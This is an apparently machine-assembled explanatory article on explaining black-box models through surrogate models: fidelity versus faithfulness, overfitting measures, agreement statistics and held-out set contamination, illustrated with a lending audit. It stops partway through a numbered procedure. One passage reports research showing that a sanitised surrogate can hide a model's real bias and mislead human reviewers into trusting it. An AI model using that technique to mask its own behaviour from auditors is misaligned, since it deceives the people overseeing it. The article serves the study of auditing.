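# Explaining a model through a surrogate that has overfit it

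## What does it mean to explain a model through a surrogate, and when is the surrogate overfit?

A machine-learning model maps inputs to outputs by a procedure fitted to examples, and people often cannot understand that procedure even when it works well. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. In either case, a common remedy is to build a second model that imitates the original and is easier to inspect. The original is the target model, and the imitation is the surrogate. The explanation is whatever a person finds in the surrogate and then claims is true of the target.

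For example, a lender in the United States that refuses an applicant must state the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read both the regulation and its purpose as requiring reasons that reflect the real basis of the decision. Suppose the decisions come from a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, none of which can be given as a reason. An analyst runs 1,000 past applications through the network, records whether it approves or refuses each one, and fits a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) to the results. The 1,000 applications and the network's decisions on them are the fit set. The tree's first question is whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and its second is whether debts exceed 40% of income. If both answers are yes, the result is a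 refusal. The analyst reports that the network refuses people with missed payments and heavy debts.

A language model can also write the surrogate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to explain 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra could only submit patient data and read back predictions. Its surrogates were formulas with a median of 128 terms, and on a test set of later patients they reproduced nearly all the variation in the models' predictions (a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match). Other researchers fit surrogates to a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of its final outputs.

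### From the surrogate to the target

The analyst argues that since the tree matches the network, and the tree refuses people with missed payments and heavy debts, the network must refuse them too. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) makes the general claim that if the tree approximates the target well enough, any issues in the target should show up in the tree. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), by the same researchers, goes further and claims that a tree that approximates well "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model".

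The premise about the tree is easy to check, since anyone can trace the branches, though it is harder with 128 terms. Any doubt about the network lies in the premise that the tree matches it. *ReasonX* (2026), a system for reasoning over decision trees, says explicitly that its users must assume high agreement between the tree and the black box before they can treat conclusions about the tree as even approximate conclusions about the black box.

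Inferring how a model works from its surrogate can succeed. Bastani and colleagues trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months. They deliberately included the time until recurrence as an input, which gives the answer away. They then extracted a seven-node surrogate tree for each of ten random splits of the data. The time until recurrence appeared in all ten trees and at the top of six. Because the researchers had planted this flaw, they knew the explanation was right.

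Their second test gave a less clear result. They trained forests to predict students' grades with gender among the inputs, and gender appeared in seven of ten surrogate trees. The other three small trees left gender out, although the forests' average predictions for male and female students still differed slightly, by 0.11 to 0.32 points on a 20-point scale. The absence of gender from a surrogate tree therefore doesn't prove that the forest ignored it, because the tree may not match the forest closely enough to show a small effect.

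### Fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness

"Matches" can mean three different things. Fidelity is the agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the target's, on a stated set of inputs and by a stated measure. Accuracy is agreement with the correct answers for the task, which for a loan means whether the borrower repaid. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, as defined in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020).

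A surrogate's accuracy can easily differ from its fidelity. If the bank's network is right about 80% of applicants and a tree is right about all of them, the tree predicts better than the network but describes it poorly. Its accuracy is 100% but its fidelity is only 80%, because it disagrees with the network on every applicant the network gets wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using true labels to judge faithfulness at all, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. A surrogate can also have high fidelity but lower accuracy than the model it explains. In the experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely tracked a neural network but predicted the real outcome worse than the network did, and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

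The difference matters when using a surrogate to learn about the world, because the target may have learned noise, and a correct description of the target will include it. Liu and Yang collected 601 unexpected medical relationships that GPT-6 Astra had read out of the unaltered stroke models, and found that 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of variables with random directions.

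Fidelity without faithfulness is more troublesome, because the surrogate matches the model's predictions but misdescribes how the model makes them. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these use age and criminal history and don't explicitly use race, but race correlates with both, so a surrogate built on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. Rudin argues that something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and may not depend on race beyond those correlations.

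Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that the same substitution can hide a real bias, because a black box that uses prohibited features can agree everywhere on the data distribution with a surrogate that omits them. They also built surrogates that nearly matched a black box for bail decisions and showed them to people working in law and criminal justice. These participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust a biased classifier after seeing the sanitised explanation than after seeing the classifier itself.

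Perfect fidelity in that theorem means perfect over the people the model actually encounters, among whom one feature can stand in for another. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) defines a stricter standard, functional equivalence, as identical output for every input in the domain of interest, and notes that most surrogates in use have to agree with the target only on a finite list of inputs. If the domain included every conceivable combination of features, including people whose race and criminal history break the usual correlation, a functionally equivalent surrogate would have to respond to the same features as the target, though it could still compute its answers from them by different steps.

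An explanation can also be faithful but have low fidelity. "The network relies heavily on missed payments" may be true, yet a decision tree that splits only once, on missed payments, may reproduce only 70% of the network's decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg find that inferring faithfulness from fidelity relies on a tacit assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Half of this assumption is usable, because a surrogate whose prediction differs from the target's is wrong about the target on that input. The recidivism example contradicts the other half, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning. Low fidelity is therefore stronger evidence against an explanation than high fidelity is for it.

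Researchers disagree about how much fidelity is enough. Rudin argues that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong a tenth of the time, so nobody should trust either the explanation or the black box. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation is an approximation that loses information, so none would meet a strict standard. They call for judging faithfulness by degree, separately for each region of the input space if necessary. How much a surrogate's errors matter depends largely on whether one can tell where they are. *ReasonX* gives each leaf of a surrogate tree an estimated probability that the black box gives the same answer there, which would let a loan officer treat a 99% leaf differently from a 70% one. But the estimate has to come from fresh inputs, because a leaf that holds a single applicant from the fit set scores 100% automatically. A more modest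 practice is to claim to explain only what the surrogate reproduces. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) does this for an essay-scoring model, using surrogates that fail to reproduce between 5% and 19% of the variance in its scores.

There is also no single agreed test of faithfulness itself. Shanklin and colleagues compare two tests. The first keeps only the inputs listed in an explanation and checks whether the target's score stays about the same. The second deletes those inputs and checks whether the score falls. They prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, if salary and tax paid carry the same information, an explanation that lists only salary will do well on the first test but badly on the second, because the target can still get that information from tax paid.

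### When the surrogate has memorized

Write $f$ for the target, $g$ for the surrogate and $x_1,\dots,x_m$ for the inputs in the fit set. Disagreement on the fit set is the fraction of those inputs on which the two differ:

$$L_{\text{fit}}(g)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\,g(x_i)\neq f(x_i)\,]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Expected disagreement is the probability that they differ on an input drawn at random from $P$, the population of inputs that the explanation is supposed to cover:

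$$L_{P}(g)=\Pr_{x\sim P}[\,g(x)\neq f(x)\,]$$

Fidelity is one minus the corresponding disagreement. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) distinguishes fidelity on a set of examples from fidelity under a probability distribution. A surrogate is overfit when $L_{\text{fit}}$ is low and $L_P$ is high. Computing $L_P$ exactly requires querying the target on the whole population, so in practice people estimate it from held-out inputs. The fidelity gap is the difference between fidelity on the fit set and fidelity on held-out inputs.

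These are the standard definitions of training error and true error, as in *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), with the target's answers in place of true labels. A target that always returns the same answer to the same input gives the surrogate noise-free labels, an advantage that ordinary learners may not have.

In the extreme case, the surrogate learns nothing that applies to new applicants. Suppose it is a table that stores the network's decisions on the analyst's 1,000 applications and returns the majority decision for any other application. It agrees with the network on every application in the fit set, so $L_{\text{fit}}=0$. If the network approves 60% of applicants, the table returns "approve" for every new applicant, as would a rule that approves everyone. Held-out agreement is therefore about 60%, and the fidelity gap is about 40 percentage points.

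One can still read "rules" off the table, each saying that an applicant with exactly this income, these debts and this payment history is refused. Such a rule correctly records a single decision but doesn't explain how the network decides. If a refused applicant's income rises by one dollar, the application no longer matches any entry, so the table approves it. The table therefore implies, absurdly, that every refused applicant could get approved by reporting an extra dollar of income.

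Memorization rarely looks this crude. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the same construction to predict whether papayas taste good from their colour and softness, and it makes no errors on the sample but is wrong half the time in general. One of their exercises is to prove that a polynomial with a threshold can express the same predictor. A decision tree grown until every applicant has its own leaf is also a table, drawn as a flowchart. Such a tree usually does better than the table on new inputs, because a new applicant lands in the leaf of a roughly similar stored applicant and gets the same decision, which is often correct. Most overfit surrogates therefore fall between the table and the rule, and the explanation read from them partly describes the target and partly reflects which applications happened to be in the fit set.

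### A general framework, and four ways to fail

Trees and tables answer only one kind of question, what the target outputs for a given input. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, offer a description broad enough for the other kinds of surrogate. (The title recalls a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained brain regions that seemed to respond, because the usual analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.) On their account an explanation is a surrogate chosen from a class of admissible ones, $\mathcal{E}$, to answer queries drawn from a distribution $\mu$, and a discrepancy measure $D$ scores each answer. The risk of an explanation $e$ is its average error over the queries:

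$$L_{\mu}(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{target's answer to } q,\ \text{answer of } e \text{ to } q)\big]$$

For the credit tree, a query asks for the network's decision on one applicant, the class is all trees up to some size, and the discrepancy is 0 if the tree and the network make the same decision and 1 if they don't. The risk is then $L_P$. A query can also concern the inside of the network, such as what it would output if someone set one internal unit to a chosen value. The framework allows researchers to pick queries on which a favoured explanation does well. Méloux and colleagues concede this and ask researchers to report their choice of queries.

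They distinguish four failures. One is estimation error, which comes from finite data, so another 1,000 applications or another random seed would have produced a different tree.

Misspecification means that even the best surrogate in the class fits badly. In the stroke study, an analyst's surrogate with 42 terms reached a mean R² of 0.988 on logistic regressions and 0.925 on neural networks. Liu and Yang fitted it on more than 11,000 patients, so sampling error probably explains little of the poorer fit to the networks. A formula of that form cannot reproduce all of a neural network's nonlinearity.

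Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues give a small example, in which a system copies an input bit, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node holds a 1. An explanation that keeps A and switches B off reproduces every output, and so does one that keeps B and switches A off. Testing more ordinary inputs cannot distinguish them, and neither can preferring the simpler explanation, because they are equally simple. Intervening on the nodes can rule them out. If A is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the system outputs 1, but the explanation that keeps only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that keeps only A, which leaves the explanation that keeps both.

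The remaining failure is a mismatch between what someone measures and what they claim. For example, someone might show that a classifier can recover a concept from a network's activations, then report this as evidence that the network computes the concept. Comparing the result with a null model, such as a network with random weights, catches much of this. In the lending case, the mismatch would be measuring how often the surrogate agrees with the network on past applicants, then claiming that the network ignores race.

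Memorization is mainly estimation error. The table's contents depend entirely on which 1,000 applications the analyst drew, and its error on the fit set, zero, is a bad estimate of its risk, 0.4. Méloux and colleagues also connect overfitting with non-identifiability, arguing that many surrogates fit any finite set of examples equally well. Their formal definition, however, concerns risk over the whole distribution of queries, where the table has a higher risk than any tree that matches the network's rule. Limiting the class of surrogates also helps prevent memorization. The trees that Bastani and colleagues compared had at most 31 nodes, so they could not have stored 1,000 separate answers.

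Other failures can look like memorization because they also involve a surrogate that seemed to match the model but misleads. A surrogate that fails on a new population of borrowers may have learned the rule for the old population well; the analyst's mistake was to assume that fidelity measured on one distribution would hold on another. A surrogate too simple for its target scores poorly on both the fit set and held-out inputs, so its fidelity gap is small. And if race predicts criminal history well enough, a tree built on race and a tree built on criminal history will have nearly the same held-out score, however many new defendants the analyst draws from the same courts.

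## How is a surrogate's agreement with its target measured?

A fidelity score depends on which inputs the analyst tests and on what counts as a match. Suppose an analyst audits a second bank, whose network approves about 85% of applicants. The analyst grows a large decision tree on the network's answers to a fit set of past applications, then runs both models on 1,000 applications outside it. The tree matches the network on 99% of the fit set but on only 90.5% of the held-out applications, a fidelity gap of 8.5 percentage points. The held-out decisions break down like this:

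| | Network approves | Network refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Tree approves | 802 | 47 |
| Tree refuses | 48 | 103 |

### Common answers, rare answers and chance

The 90.5% is top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which both models rank the same answer first. Let $p_f(k\mid x)$ be the probability that the target gives to answer $k$ on input $x$, and $p_g(k\mid x)$ the surrogate's probability. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, compute agreement over $n$ inputs as

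$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k p_f(k\mid x_i)=\arg\max_k p_g(k\mid x_i)\big]$$

This measure overstates how well a surrogate matches its target when one answer is much more common than the other. A rule that approves everyone would agree with the network on 85% of applicants, and so would a lookup table that had memorized the fit set. The tree agrees with the network on only 55 more applicants than either of these, out of a possible 150.

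Someone who reads the tree probably wants to know why the bank refuses people, and refusals are the rare class. The F1 score measures agreement on one chosen class. If $a$ is the number of inputs that both models put in that class, $b$ the number that only the surrogate puts there, and $c$ the number that only the target does, then

$$F_1=\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

For refusals this is $206/301$, or 0.68. The 802 joint approvals don't enter the formula, so testing on thousands more applicants whom both models approve would raise top-1 agreement but leave F1 unchanged. F1 does depend on the choice of class, and for approvals it is 0.94 on the same data. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also lists a simpler option for imbalanced data: reporting fidelity separately for each class. The tree reproduces 94% of the network's approvals and 69% of its refusals.

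Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) recounts the reasoning of Jacob Cohen, who proposed the measure in 1960: two judges will agree some of the time by chance, and the frequency with which each judge uses each category determines how often. Kappa is the excess over that chance level, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

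$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_k P_f(k)\,P_g(k)$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_f(k)$ and $P_g(k)$ are the shares of inputs to which the target and the surrogate give answer $k$. Both models in the audit approve about 85% of applicants. Two unrelated models with those rates would both approve $0.85^2=72.25\%$ of applicants and both refuse $0.15^2=2.25\%$, so chance agreement is 74.5%. Held-out kappa is $(0.905-0.745)/(1-0.745)$, or about 0.63. Kappa on the fit set would be 0.96 if the approval rates were the same.

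Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if a surrogate copies the target's answer with some probability and otherwise answers at random, at the target's own rates, kappa equals the probability of copying. The analyst would therefore get a kappa of 0.63 from a surrogate that copied the network on 63% of applicants and flipped a weighted coin for the rest. The tree doesn't work this way, but the comparison makes its agreement with the network look weaker than the 90.5% figure does.

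Kappa has its own distortions. It is low whenever the two models use the answers at different rates. If the tree refused only 5% of applicants and the network agreed with every one of those refusals, agreement would be 90% but kappa only 0.46. Kappa also falls sharply when one answer dominates, even between models that seldom disagree. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares the labels that two models give to research papers, therefore adds Gwet's AC1, a statistic that stays stable in this case. With two classes, AC1 sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of inputs that the two models put in one of the classes. That stability is a drawback when auditing a surrogate:

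| Measure on the held-out applications | Tree | Rule that approves everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 90.5% | 85.0% |
| F1 for refusals | 0.68 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

By AC1 the tree is barely better than a rule that ignores the application. Kappa and F1 separate them clearly.

### Probabilities and numbers

All of these measures discard the models' confidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples, adapted here to loans. Two models that put the probability of approval at 49% and 51% disagree on the decision, although they are practically identical. If they put it at 99% and 51%, they agree on the decision, although only the first is sure of it.

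The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full distributions:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k p_f(k\mid x_i)\,\log\frac{p_f(k\mid x_i)}{p_g(k\mid x_i)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as the surrogate gives less probability to answers that are likely under the target. With natural logarithms, the 49/51 pair has a divergence of 0.0008. The 99/51 pair has a divergence of 0.62 if the confident model is the target, but 1.57 if it is the surrogate, so a report has to state the direction. KL has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to any answer that is possible under the target. Overgrown decision trees routinely produce such zeros, because a leaf that holds only approved applicants gives refusal a probability of zero.

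Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, instead use the squared Hellinger distance, which they consider more numerically stable. For one input it is $\tfrac12\sum_k\big(\sqrt{p_f(k\mid x)}-\sqrt{p_g(k\mid x)}\big)^2$, which never exceeds 1. They call this loss "fidelity", so lower fidelity is better in their results, the reverse of the usual convention.

For targets that output a number, such as a price or a risk score, the common measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

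$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-\bar f\,\big)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the target's average output. A surrogate that always returns that average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The denominator makes the score depend on how varied the test inputs are. The same typical error of 5 points gives a high $R^2$ if the target's scores range from 0 to 100 and a poor one if they all lie between 40 and 60.

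Some researchers report the squared correlation, $r^2$, which looks similar but ignores scale. A surrogate that always returns half the target's score has an $r^2$ of 1. Easy distinctions between groups can inflate either number. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models' confidence on yes-or-no questions. The $r^2$ was 0.66 over all questions but 0.42 and 0.35 when the questions were split by correct answer, so much of the overall match came from both models getting the answers right.

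### How many held-out inputs are enough?

The 90.5% is an estimate from 1,000 applications, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% interval, based on the normal approximation, is

$$\hat A\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat A(1-\hat A)}{n}}$$

which for the audit runs from about 88.7% to 92.3%. Kappa is less certain, because dividing by $1-p_e$ magnifies the error. Its interval is roughly 0.56 to 0.70. For smaller samples or more complicated scores, Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which draws many new samples of the same size from the held-out results, with replacement, and recomputes kappa on each. In their simulations, intervals were still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials.

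If agreement is around 90%, measuring it to within one percentage point takes $1.96^2\times0.9\times0.1/0.01^2$, or about 3,500 inputs. As a check, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives a margin of about 0.6 percentage points for a 90% accurate classifier on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, which has 10,000 test images.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a more cautious answer. It holds for any true level of agreement and any sample size, without the normal approximation:

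$$\Pr\big(|\hat A-A|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 gives $n=\ln(40)/0.0002$, or about 18,400. This is larger than 3,500 because the guarantee covers the worst case.

An auditor who can query the target may be able to use the larger sample of 18,400 applications, because measuring fidelity requires only the network's answer to each one, which takes a single query. Measuring accuracy would require knowing which applicants repaid. Finding that many real applications is harder than getting the network's answers.

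### Why accurate models agree without imitation

Even a precise estimate of agreement does not show that the surrogate learned anything specific to its target. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three independently trained classifiers that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs. They would both be right on 55% and make the same mistakes on another 5%. The middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%, because their errors cover at most 30% of inputs and both are right on the rest. The middle model therefore looks like a better copy of the strongest than the weakest does, although neither was trained to copy it.

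*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) gives general limits on how often two models are both right. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, the share of inputs that both get right is at least $a+b-1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of $a$ and $b$. Where the share falls between those limits depends on how their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, two models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of inputs. If there are only two possible answers, they also agree on the 1% of inputs that both get wrong.

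Suppose both the network and the tree in the audit are right about 90% of applicants. The expected agreement is then 82%, above the 74.5% that kappa assumed, and the same correction gives $(0.905-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or 0.47. Kappa's baseline is too low here because it is the agreement expected if each model approved applicants at random, at its own overall approval rate.

The 82% is probably also too generous, since models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies. One pair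 with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. No formula based only on accuracies or answer rates can predict this overlap, so the baseline has to be measured experimentally.

Stanton and colleagues designed such an experiment for distillation, in which a student network is trained to imitate a teacher network. They trained a second student in the same way, but from another independently trained teacher, and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. Because the second student was not trained on the first teacher's outputs, any agreement came from the task, the data and the training method. Such students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the students trained to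 imitate it.

In the audit, the control takes four steps:

1. Train a second network on the bank's records in the same way as the first, but from a different random starting point.
2. Record the second network's decisions on the same fit set.
3. Grow a second tree on those decisions, with the same settings.
4. Measure how often the second tree agrees with the *first* network on the 1,000 held-out applications.

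If the second tree agrees with the first network 80% of the time, then about 10 points of the original tree's 90.5% could only have come from the network it was fitted to. If the second tree scores 89%, the difference is only 1.5 points, or 15 applicants. Both trees are tested on the same applicants, so the analyst can count those on whom only one tree matches the network. If the original tree alone matches on 38 applicants and the second tree alone matches on 23, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 3 points, so the original tree's advantage might be luck.

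Even with a strong control, the original tree may be right about the network, because the two networks may have learned the same rule, so one tree could describe both. To find out whether the tree captures anything particular to the bank's network, the analyst can look at applicants on whom the two networks disagree. If the tree matches the bank's network on only about half of them, it has captured little of what distinguishes that network. The whole exercise requires training a comparable network, which an auditor without the bank's records can't do.

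Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, use a simpler version, with an independent network as the control instead of a second student. This network starts from the same initial weights as the teacher but is trained on the data in a different order. On the image dataset TinyImageNet, the independent network disagreed with the teacher on 15.3% of test images and the distilled student on 15.1%, so the student's 85% agreement is little evidence that it copied the teacher. When they trained the teacher on randomly altered images, disagreement was 19.6% for the independent network and 13.6% for the student.

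They also measure agreement separately on the teacher's correct answers and on its errors. In the second experiment, distillation raised agreement on the teacher's errors by about 12 percentage points over the best control, far more than it raised agreement on the correct answers. A surrogate that has only learned the task will tend to differ from the target where the target is wrong, so agreement on errors is better evidence of imitation, but the analyst must know the right answers to measure it.

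### How a held-out set can fail

The held-out score exposes memorization only if the held-out inputs are new, because a surrogate that has memorized its training data can also match the target on copies or near-copies of that data. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two standard image datasets, had duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. Many were the same photograph with shifted colours or a different crop, which a search for identical files would miss. One network had an error rate of 26.1% on the whole CIFAR-100 test set but 2.9% on the duplicated images. After Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the error rates of six networks rose by an average of 2.7 points.

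The number of duplicates found depends on the definition. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* reports about 8% in CIFAR-10, more than twice as many. These experiments measured accuracy, but duplicates can also inflate a surrogate's agreement with its target, since the network usually makes the same decision for a near-copy of an application the surrogate has stored. Duplicates in the test set also lower the scores of methods meant to prevent memorization, relative to other methods. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a training method that suppresses memorization reduced performance less on the cleaned version of CIFAR-100 than on the original.

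Suppose 300 of the 1,000 held-out applications come from people who also appear in the fit set with almost the same details, and the tree matches the network on 99% of those 300, as it does on the fit set. Then it matches on only 608 of the other 700, or 86.9%. If the network also approves 85% of this group, the tree's agreement is less than two percentage points higher than that of the rule that approves everyone.

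Repeated tuning spoils a held-out set more gradually. If the analyst tries 20 versions of the tree and reports the one with the best held-out score, the choice favours versions that scored well by luck. If all 20 had a true agreement of 90% and independent errors, the best would score about 91.8% on 1,000 applications. Versions of one tree make overlapping errors, so the real inflation would be smaller. Analysts usually guard against this by dividing the data into a fit set, a set for choosing among versions, and a final set that they use once. Without a final set, the analyst can use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in all 20 scores at once, but the sample needed for a one-point margin rises from 18,400 to about 33,400.

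Researchers have tuned models on public benchmarks for years. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* reports that accuracy on a new CIFAR-10 test set fell by more than sampling error could explain. Near-duplicates in the old test set could account for at most one percentage point of the drop. The drop alone doesn't show that tuning was the cause, since the new images may also have been harder.

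An accurate average can also hide the cases that prompted the audit. The tree's 69% agreement on refusals comes from only 150 applicants, so its 95% interval runs from about 61% to 76%. Estimates for smaller groups are even less certain. If the 1,000 applications include 20 from recent immigrants, a tree that mismatched the network on all 20 could still score 90.5% overall. Even agreement on all 20 wouldn't establish that the tree matches the network for this group, since a tree with a true disagreement rate of 14% would match on all 20 about one time in 20. The analyst has to deliberately collect more of the rare cases and report agreement on them separately.

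Splitting the data by group keeps near-duplicates from appearing in both the training and test sets. All applications from one person or household go in the same set. If a researcher generates prompts for a language model by filling names into 50 sentence templates, all prompts from a given template go in the same set. Otherwise, a surrogate that has memorized how the target responds to a template will be tested on that template with a new name. The right grouping depends on the claim being tested. A random split is fair for a claim about the bank's existing customers, who will reappear with similar details, but a claim about new customers or new branches has to be tested on customers or branches that are absent from the training set.

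Grouping also reduces the effective sample size. If the 1,000 applications come from 200 households with five each, and matches within a household have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 333 independent applications. The margin of error then grows from 1.8 points to 3.1. Chlenski and colleagues measure responses to 27,516 pieces of 3,270 prompts, and they allow for this grouping by resampling whole prompts in their bootstrap.

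Another check, described in the research centre DFKI's online catalogue of evaluation metrics, is to measure fidelity on the original inputs and again after slightly changing each one. A large difference, as the lookup table would show, may mean that the surrogate has overfit to particular inputs.

### When a good match misses what makes the target accurate

*Faithful to What?* offers a fidelity measure for one kind of surrogate, the linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Its linearity score, $\lambda(f)$, is the $R^2$ between a network's outputs and the best linear approximation to them:

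$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))},\qquad g=\arg\min_{h\ \text{linear}}\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-h(x))^2\big]$$

A score near 1 means that a linear formula reproduces the network's outputs almost completely. For each dataset, the experiments compare three models: a neural network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions, and a linear baseline fitted directly to the true outcomes. The last three columns give each model's $R^2$ against those outcomes, so they measure accuracy:

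| Dataset | Linearity score | Network | Linear baseline | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | about −0.01 | about −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The synthetic data follow $y=x\sin x$ plus a little noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is nearly flat and captures none of its shape. The network learned the curve well, and the linearity score correctly shows that no linear surrogate can describe it.

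In the insurance case, the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, yet it predicts actual costs worse than either the network or the baseline. The network's advantage over the baseline must therefore lie mostly in the 8% of variation that the surrogate leaves out.

The surrogate's lower score than the baseline needs a different explanation. If both linear models are fitted by least squares to the same data, they can differ only if the network's errors follow a linear trend in the inputs. A drop from 0.78 to 0.67 would mean that this trend accounts for 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network leaves unexplained, so a linear correction would remove most of the network's error. A trend that large seems implausible, and some of the drop may come from the particular split or fitting procedure. *Faithful to What?* gives no margin of error for these scores.

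A third experiment trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, and also tested it on the lowest and highest tenths. The linearity score was about 0.65 for both the middle and the highest incomes, meaning the surrogate tracked the network equally well in both ranges. The surrogate predicted prices clearly worse than the network for middle incomes, but better for the highest incomes, because the network's accuracy had deteriorated there. The linearity score did not reflect this reversal. For the lowest incomes, the score fell to 0.29.

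The insurance result and the reversal among the highest incomes concern accuracy, not faithfulness to the network. The insurance surrogate predicts costs poorly, but it may still be a fair summary of what the network predicts for most customers. It can't explain why the network outperforms a linear model, because a linear surrogate omits anything nonlinear. The results for the synthetic curve and the lowest incomes are evidence against faithfulness, because in both cases the surrogate gets the network's predictions wrong. A single score over all incomes would largely hide the low-income failure.

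Memorization probably didn't cause any of these failures either, since a linear formula with a few weights has little capacity to store individual answers. Even a linearity score of 1 would not show how the network computes its outputs. DFKI lists other tests that compare how the two models reach their outputs, such as whether the same features matter most to both, or whether the same small change to an application would reverse both decisions.

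## What goes wrong when a simple model is fitted to a black box's answers?

A decision tree can overfit even when it is too small to store individual answers. CART, the usual algorithm for growing a tree, picks the question at each node that best separates the target's answers for the examples that reach that node. Each question divides the examples, so the next one is chosen using fewer.

Bastani and colleagues set out to explain a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features. They had 404 training patients. In a decision tree fitted to the forest's answers, a node five questions deep holds about 13 of those patients if every question splits them evenly. Suppose that 10 patients reach a node, that the forest rates five as high risk and five as low, and that all 384 features are coin flips unrelated to the forest's answers. Any one feature has a 1 in 512 chance of separating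 the two groups perfectly, so the chance that at least one does is about 53%. With 20 patients, it is below 0.1%. If a feature does separate the 10 patients perfectly, CART will split on it, the tree will match the forest on all 10, and anyone reading the tree will find a rule that the forest doesn't use.

### Sampling new inputs for every split

An analyst who can query the target has an advantage over ordinary learners, because the target will also label invented patients. Bastani and colleagues use this to give every split as much data as the first:

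1. Fit a probability distribution $P$ to the original inputs. They use a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves), with features that vary independently within each component.
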